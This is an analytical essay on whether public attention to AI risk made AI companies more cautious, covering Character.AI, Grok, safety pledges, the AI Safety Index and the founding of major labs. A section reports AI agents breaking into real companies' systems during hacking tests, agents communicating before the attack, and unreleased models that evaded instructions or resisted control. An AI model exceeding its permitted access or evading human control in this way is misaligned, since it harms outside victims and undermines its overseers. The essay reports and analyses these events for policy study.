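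In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which did not ask companies to do anything specific. In July, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security. OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left.

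Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic was still following the policy in May 2025, when it introduced the stronger safeguards the policy required against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It describes the cost as reasonable.

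The publicity of 2023 probably helped produce these promises, since it made governments want something from the companies. But Anthropic also wanted to influence its rivals and future laws, and the leaders of all three companies were already saying they were worried. There is no good evidence that the letter or the statement delayed the training of any model.

### Character.AI and the deaths of minors

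Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with one of these chatbots. His death became widely known that October, when his mother sued the company. Character.AI immediately announced new safety measures, including a pop-up message that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline.

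Other families sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Setzer case go ahead, and in September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. In late October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI said that by 25 November it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

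Character.AI's ban qualifies as a costly action because the company gave up some of its keenest customers and outsiders could test the ban by trying to get round it. By the company's own count, though, minors made up less than a tenth of users. The ban was still in force in January 2026, when Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with several families.

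Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. The order of events suggests that liability and the threat of new law mattered more than the coverage. The company added a pop-up after worldwide coverage in October 2024, but it announced the ban only a year later, after more lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a bill. A company that already faces several lawsuits over children's deaths has a strong financial reason to prevent another. Publicity may still have contributed indirectly, because parents who read about the first lawsuit could recognise what had happened to their own children.

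Public concern about chatbots and children did not quickly lead AI companies to plan adequately for controlling advanced AI. Carrier Management (2025) reported in December that public concern had grown after several cases of suicide and self-harm, but that an expert assessment had found that none of the major companies had a robust strategy for controlling the superintelligent systems they were racing to build.

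### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok posted its results publicly, so journalists could document the harm without needing a leak or a lawsuit.

On 9 January X restricted Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another investigation on 14 January, and X said the same day that it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

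xAI gave up one feature of one product, so the action was costly only in a small way, and it didn't fully work. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks still obtained sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

Press coverage seems to have been essential here, since it alerted officials in many countries to the images within days. But those officials, unlike journalists, could block the product or fine the company, often under laws that already covered such images. The stricter limits came only after two countries had used those powers. There is no visible sign that staff pressure or internal testing influenced the decision.

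### AI models that broke into real companies

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July, according to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison. These included an unreleased model more capable than any the company was selling. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities.

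Other companies then made their own disclosures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

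Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, which left OpenAI little choice but to disclose it too. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could probably have traced the attack eventually. According to Fortune (2026), the pressure on OpenAI to publish a fuller account came mainly from security researchers, executives and others in the industry. They understood the subject and needed the details to protect their own systems, so their pressure was quite different from a campaign to alarm the public.

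OpenAI later published a technical report with a plan to restrict network access during research, isolate tests more securely and monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI also found that guardrails already used in its public products would have detected the intrusion, so part of the remedy requires fairly little new work. The plan should make tests safer, but it delays nothing and outsiders cannot easily inspect a company's internal network, so it does not amount to a clear sacrifice by the company.

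The later disclosures resemble what Johnson found in American workplaces, where publicity about one employer made nearby employers more careful. But a company that learned of OpenAI's mistake through a private industry channel might have searched its own records just as thoroughly. The publicity and the information about the mistake arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Politicians also responded quickly, though not always with new proposals. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as a reason for it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The bill would require companies to report certain serious events only if they happen outside structured testing, so it might well have exempted the breach its sponsors cited. According to Hiscott,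 Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*, other members of Congress demanded urgent action after learning that OpenAI's agents had been communicating with one another before the attack.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic made a bigger concession in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting in outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would work inside the company, much as resident examiners work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

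OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four also publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope of each assessment with them, can redact confidential information and can ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have given up some control over what the public learns, and the evaluators' reports will show whether they have real access. Anthropic's arrangement is the clearer concession because the company has a narrower right to interfere. Neither arrangement has been in place long enough to show what happens when an evaluator wants to publish something damaging just before a major release.

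The first reason Amodei gave for slowing down in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. A chief executive would know about that change in the technology without press coverage, and Amodei did not present the idea as a response to bad press. But he wrote within days of Anthropic's last disclosure of a break-in, when an offer of independent scrutiny would have been unusually valuable to the company's reputation.

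Government pressure was also growing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had both acted before news of that deadline, but they may have expected it.

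Competition for staff may also explain why one company's concession spreads to others. Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". His account is self-serving and he gives no data for it. Still, it fits Johnson's finding that publicity works best where workers have bargaining power, and it would require only that a few hundred sought-after researchers care about safety.

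### The models that companies held back

On 24 November, Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources described a debate over unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

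Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay ran from November to January and would give staff time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

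Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the abilities of future ones. The company calls the waiting period experimental.

The Axios story almost certainly did not cause the delay, because Anthropic had already decided on it when a spokesperson mentioned the delay in that story. Earlier publicity could have played a part. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes pressure that had been mounting for months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Anthropic was also losing the support of some natural allies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports growing criticism from the AI safety community, and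 *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) names the Future of Life Institute among the critics.

Amodei denied that a security incident, or a credible fear of one, was behind the delay, and said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The reported test results and staff concerns explain the decision better than publicity does. But the staff were also using publicity. Executives know that employees who fear profit will come first can talk to a journalist when arguing inside the company fails.

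It is uncertain how much the delay hurt Anthropic. If its closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the news, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. Investors may have believed that caution would spare the company an accident or stricter regulation, or something else may have mattered more to them. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, a concession that investors welcome hurts a company less than it appears to, and other companies should find it easier to copy.

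Outsiders also struggle to check a delay in pretraining, because companies do not normally publish their training schedules. METR's staff may be able to confirm it. OpenAI's response is even harder to assess, because a spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which commits it to very little.

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't necessarily make it safe, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. A company could stop selling its best models but keep using them to build better ones. This would protect the public from misuse but do much less to prevent loss of control.

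Governments had already slowed some releases before the summer's break-ins became public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess the model. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. The companies lost time and customers through these delays, which officials obtained on national security grounds without waiting for a public campaign.

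### Promises that companies loosened

Over the same period, some companies weakened promises that critics could hold them to. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. This requirement applied regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic removed it in February 2026, while public concern about AI was rising.

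The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, in two situations:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
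- **Every relevant competitor has strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

Suppose instead that two companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. Neither promise applies, so Anthropic could go ahead. A promise to stop would matter most in this situation, but Anthropic would also lose the most by keeping it.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the changes went both ways.

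| Version, 2026 | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | No promise to pause regardless of rivals | Regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1, April | None obvious | Makes explicit that Anthropic may pause even when no promise requires it |
| 3.2, April | None obvious | The trust that helps to oversee Anthropic can demand outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3, May | Unclear: a revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
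| 3.4, July | At least 200 employees see full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

In version 3.4, Anthropic also chose the less demanding interpretation of its threshold for automated AI research. If AI progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old speed, AI research tools that kept it steady would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The decision is reasonable for that purpose, but it also means that AI could take over much of the company's research without triggering either promise to delay.

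Anthropic gave three main reasons for the February rewrite. First, its tests had become ambiguous, because models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but that did not prove they were dangerous. Second, governments had been slow to act and cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable national spy agencies, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

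If the second reason is sincere, it shows one way public attention can fail to produce corporate caution. Anthropic had hoped that its warnings would help persuade governments to bind all AI companies. Public concern grew, but federal safety law did not follow, and Anthropic concluded that it could not be the only company bound. A company that simply wanted more freedom could give the same explanation. Competition is enough to explain the change, and if it is the cause, companies are most likely to drop the promises that are hardest to keep.

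The rewrite brought Anthropic unusually specific bad publicity, because critics could compare the old promise with the new one. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Anthropic did not restore the old promise. In version 3.1, released five weeks after the rewrite, it reminded readers that it might still pause. In December, it still listed version 3.4 as current.

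Anthropic delayed its next model in November, after it had given up its general promise to pause. The wording of its framework would have been a poor guide to its conduct in either direction. Some of the softer commitments have also produced results. Anthropic published a redacted version of the August 2026 *Risk Report* that the new policy required. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October it finished one of its published goals, an automated way of attacking its own safeguards, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic set that goal and judged whether it had been met.

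OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. By the summer of 2026, outside reviewers were still urging OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers and to make its thresholds measurable.

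Laws have made AI companies more cautious, at least in their paperwork. California, New York and the European Union now require or expect frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and several companies expanded their safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. But companies may promise less if they can be punished for breaking their promises. Anthropic keeps its legally required documents separate from its voluntary policy, which leaves it free to change the voluntary one.

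### What the AI Safety Index can measure

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

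Grades run from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The July scores and those in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* provide no evidence that rising attention had made companies safer overall.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
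| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, but most of the changes are too small to interpret. The institute added two indicators on current harms between the editions, and one strict reviewer can shift the average of seven reviewers' scores. A difference of 0.03 lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C. xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell by enough to take more seriously. xAI received an F for current harms both before and after the Grok scandal.

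The reviewers' comments were harsher than these small changes suggest. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The four companies had also reversed bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

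Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− even though the company dropped its promise to pause during the same months. The reviewers recommended restoring the promise, but they also praised the framework's detail and its commitment to outside audits. When an index adds together many features, a company can earn a higher grade for a longer and clearer document even after dropping its most demanding promise.

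A more general objection is that the Index rewards disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than in any other area. Reviewers can also give more credit to a company that publishes its problems and fills in the questionnaire, so a careful but secretive company would score badly.

The objection has some force, but the information-sharing grades do not explain the ranking. Converting the published July letter grades into numbers and averaging the six areas gives Anthropic about 2.6. Without information sharing, the averages are about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta, so the top four stay in the same order. This check is rough because disclosure also affects the other five areas, since reviewers cannot give credit for a risk assessment they have never seen.

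The Index also comes from an organisation that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence and wrote the 2023 pause letter. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the arrival of embedded evaluators and Anthropic's delay. The next edition will be a better test of whether the summer's events changed anything.

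### Which harms drew the fastest response

The episodes differ greatly in how long companies took to make a substantial change after the problem became widely known.

| What became public | First substantial change | Time taken | Costly action? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Limits on editing pictures of real people | About two weeks | Slightly | Only in part |
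| Break-ins during AI tests | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Three months | Yes, in control | Too early to tell |
| 2023 warnings of catastrophe | First safety framework | Six months | Only when followed at a cost | The framework did, the promise to pause did not |
| Deaths linked to Character.AI | Ban on open-ended chats for minors | One year | Yes, in customers | At least until the settlements |
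| Staff fears about unreleased models | Delay in pretraining | Already under way | Probably, in speed | Too early to tell |

Identifiable victims seem to help, but they don't fully explain how quickly companies acted. No harm in these episodes was worse than the death of a child, yet Character.AI took a year to remove minors from its main product, while xAI restricted Grok's images in about two weeks. The law was much clearer about the images. Officials in several countries already had the authority to act against them, whereas American courts were still deciding whether a company is liable for what its chatbot tells a teenager.

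Companies also responded more readily when the remedy did less harm to their business. xAI could disable one kind of image editing and keep the rest of its business, and Character.AI could add a pop-up on the day of the first lawsuit. Character.AI took much longer to ban minors, which meant losing customers. The pause that campaigners requested in 2023 would have stopped a company's most important work while its rivals caught up, and no company agreed to it. Baron and Diermeier's model predicts this pattern.

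People worried about loss of control had warned for years that AI systems would escape their developers' restrictions, and companies had responded mostly with documents. The July 2026 break-ins provided a concrete case, with a named victim and thousands of log entries, and within three months Anthropic had given outsiders access. The break-ins also showed companies directly that their precautions had failed, so engineers and executives had reason to act even without press coverage. To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers would need a similar break-in that a company discovered and fixed without telling anyone. If such cases exist, METR's staff are now among the few outsiders in a position to find them.

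## Warnings that drew money and talent into building AI

People worried about AI risk helped to create or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies now under pressure to be careful. Some critics, including people in AI safety, think this was a disaster. They argue that warnings about advanced AI convinced a few rich and talented people that it was possible and enormously important, and that some of them responded by building it. If so, attention to the danger has sped up AI development, and this harm has to be weighed against any gains in funding, research careers or corporate caution.

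### How DeepMind found its first big investor

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, gave a talk about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about machines that might rapidly make themselves far smarter than people. Its host was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believed in the power of AI but feared that it could destroy humanity, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. The investor Peter Thiel paid for the conference. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted one minute with Thiel.

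Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing what to say to Thiel, according to Business Insider. He knew Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's home he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to a meeting the next day and later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

People worried about AI gave DeepMind access to money, but there is little sign that Thiel invested out of worry. At the 2009 summit he said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the Singularity taking too long to arrive. Few people took AGI seriously at the time, and those who were hopeful about it went to the same conference as those who feared it. Jaan Tallinn, now a major AI safety donor, also invested, though he has said his fund missed the first round and ended up with only about 1% of the company.

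### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, and in January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog in February 2015.

Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how he and Sam Altman moved from worrying about AI to building it. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory where safety would be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. They announced OpenAI that December.

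Fear clearly influenced Musk, but *Superintelligence* may not have been its main source. According to Fortune (2023), Musk said he had grown alarmed because Google's co-founder Larry Page did not care about AI safety. The concentration of AI talent at Google also worried him, especially after it acquired DeepMind. Musk's biographer dates an argument between the two friends to 2013, before the book appeared. If that date is right, Page's remarks alarmed Musk before the book could have.

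Musk's donations suggest that a warning can raise more money for building AI than for making it safe. In November 2015 he told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The $1 billion was 100 times the $10 million he gave for safety research, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from him, which is less than four and a half times that gift. OpenAI also spent some of its money on safety research.

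Musk also wanted publicity for the new laboratory. He thought the announcement should appeal to the general public because it was valuable to have people "root for us to succeed", and he later wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Among these founding stories, this is the clearest case of an AI developer seeking public attention to help itself grow.

Most of OpenAI's first researchers probably joined to build AGI rather than out of fear of AI. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman recalls that the pitch was "just come build AGI", which he says was so heretical that it appealed only to original thinkers. Money also helped. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each because it expected large counteroffers from DeepMind.

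### Anthropic's founders and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Dario Amodei, a former vice-president at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) describes him as close to the effective altruism movement. It says people who build AI despite fearing it reason that if conscientious people do not develop it with appropriate limits, worse people will. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both AI safety donors, invested in Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million, which Tallinn led.

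Concern about AI risk had a more direct role at Anthropic than at DeepMind. But Anthropic's founders had already been building advanced AI at OpenAI, so their departure moved skilled people from one developer to another. If they sped up AI overall, they probably did so by raising new money and giving OpenAI another competitor.

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) treats the remark as a shot at a critic, and Altman may well have enjoyed the irony. But Altman is well placed to know why OpenAI began, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.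 The claim that he did more than anyone else is much harder to accept, because it ranks him above the researchers who made neural networks work.

These cases are about persuading a few wealthy or skilled people. DeepMind found its investor four years before the first wave of publicity about AI risk. OpenAI's founding overlapped with that wave, but it depended on two acquaintances who were worried about a company whose leader one of them knew well. The cases are a reason to be careful about which billionaires and researchers hear the argument that AI could be immensely powerful, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when millions of people hear it.

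### Newcomers who take jobs at AI companies

Public attention could also speed up AI development if people who become worried end up doing capabilities work, the work of making models more powerful. In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes. Of the 72 people in the results, 78% were working on alignment or control, and one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

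The true share of alumni who moved into capabilities work was probably higher, because only 46% responded in time. MATS later listed two more people who had chosen the capabilities option, bringing the total to three. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one alongside alignment work. The third was helping safety start-ups at a business incubator, which is hardly capabilities work. If one in ten of the roughly 85 alumni who did not respond had also moved into capabilities, the share would be about 6%. That would still be small, but MATS selects people for their commitment to safety, so people who first hear about AI risk in a video may behave differently.

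Some effective altruists objected to 80,000 Hours listing jobs at AI companies for viewers of its AI 2027 video. One academic who had worked with OpenAI on AI policy argued that safety work inside companies often helps them sell products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it made chatbots much more useful. The academic also thought policy staff had made OpenAI look more trustworthy than it was, and that jobs at companies had drawn people away from universities, where they could have criticised the industry independently.

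80,000 Hours replied that its policy is not to advertise capabilities roles at frontier companies, and that it aims to list jobs that can contribute meaningfully to safety. It also argues that people inside these companies have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees whose objections to the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left and co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Their cases better illustrate what someone can do after working at an AI company than by staying at one.

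Much of this dispute depends on whom the company would have hired instead. If the alternative is someone equally skilled who cares less about safety, a worried recruit makes the company more cautious and almost no faster. But if good candidates are as scarce as MATS's co-director says, the recruit may add a good deal of both caution and speed. 80,000 Hours has not published figures on how many viewers took jobs at AI companies because of the video.

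### Whether warnings sell AI

Another version of the charge is that warnings advertise the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar stock market listings need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history. He suggests that a technology said to be capable of killing everyone will also seem capable of handling work emails. Jacobin uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it.

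Neither article accuses those who give warnings of lying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his warning of extinction was "not a marketing stunt", and Jacobin accepts that he was sincere. Serazio thinks such warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Neither article identifies anyone who bought or invested because of a warning.

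Serazio's own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than 70 recent commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies that pay to reach consumers seem to prefer presenting AI as a helpful assistant, though fear could still work better on investors.

Share prices offer a rough test of whether warnings from AI laboratories work as advertising for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026. If their warnings had worked as advertising, shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips, should have risen. On the Monday they fell by more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, attributes the gains to investors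 who had begun to favour companies that could profit from spending less on AI. On that explanation, the gains don't show that investors were impressed by AI's power.

But the test is weak. The laboratories' leaders were asking for slower development as well as warning of danger, and a slowdown would hurt Nvidia however impressive the technology sounded. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that rising oil prices, bond yields and expectations of higher interest rates also contributed to the market's fall that day. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so they had no public share price to react. OpenAI confirmed that it had put off its listing until 2027, which would be odd if the warnings were a sales campaign. Anthropic's listing succeeded that autumn, as the advertising argument implies it would, but strong demand for its models could also explain that.

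Companies might also issue warnings to influence regulation. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, also argued that the warnings were a distraction, citing military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The companies could plausibly benefit in these ways even if every warning were accurate.

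Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people can believe that without wanting to buy it. A better test would show some business customers a warning about a new model's dangerous abilities and others an ordinary product announcement, then compare how many in each group bought access.

### Whether these companies would have existed anyway

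One reply to the charge that warnings sped up AI development is that commercial incentives would have produced these companies anyway. This is true only if someone else would have funded similar work at about the same time and attracted similar researchers.

Commercial interest in AI predated OpenAI. Google had bought a start-up founded by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and hired Ilya Sutskever, who later left at Musk's urging to co-found OpenAI. Facebook verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. Companies that paid such salaries would have kept improving AI regardless of what Bostrom wrote.

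AGI was a much less popular goal than AI in general. Altman says in Fortune (2025) that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. He has a reason to make OpenAI's beginnings sound brave, but Hassabis's long pursuit of one sympathetic billionaire suggests that money for AGI was hard to find. The argument that investment would have come without the warnings is therefore more convincing for AI in general than for DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015. It is strongest for Anthropic, because by 2021 investors had already seen from OpenAI's GPT-3 what large language models could do.

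Altman made this argument when he proposed OpenAI, saying that AI was going to happen anyway. But even if AI was inevitable, OpenAI could make it arrive sooner. If OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by two years, safety researchers lost two years to prepare, even though someone would eventually have built it. Defenders of the companies need to show that the companies made little difference to the date.

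### Whether worried founders run companies differently

Others accept that the warnings helped to create these companies but think the world is better off with safety-minded people in charge of them. They are right only if the founders' concern made their companies more careful than the likely alternatives, and if that extra care outweighs any time lost.

There is some evidence of extra care. Before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an agreement that would put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an ethics board, according to a source who spoke to Hodson. The board's membership was secret, so outsiders could not judge how independent it was. The top three companies in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* also all had founders who took catastrophic risk seriously from the start.

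Musk's later company, xAI, is an exception, which suggests that a founder's worry about AI does not guarantee a careful company. Musk had warned about AI for years before founding xAI, yet it scored about half as much as Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016.

Competition may also limit what worried people can do inside an AI company. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, write that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Musk and Altman added to that pressure when they founded OpenAI to compete with Google,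 as did Amodei and his colleagues when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Each group may have made its own company more careful while making it harder for any company to stop.

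## Earlier scientific warnings and research money

AI companies say that competition keeps any one of them from slowing down alone. Molecular biologists were also competing with one another in 1974, when they agreed to stop a class of experiments, and all of them did. That episode, the campaign against nuclear arms in the 1980s and the scare over nanotechnology in the early 2000s all happened long enough ago that we can see what became of the people and the rules after press coverage faded.

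### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By the early 1970s they could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and a few colleagues published an open letter asking for a moratorium on some experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. The moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed it.

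The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Participants had little data, as Berg (1995) later acknowledged, but they concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. They kept the ban on the most worrying experiments and called for "biological containment", which meant using strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* so weak that they would die almost at once outside the laboratory.

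Newspapers had paid little attention until then. Time reports that the scientists went home thinking they had calmed the public, but scare headlines followed, and Senator Ted Kennedy held a hearing two months later. Public alarm came too late to have caused the moratorium. Biologists had already given up months of work in a competitive field because a few respected colleagues asked them to.

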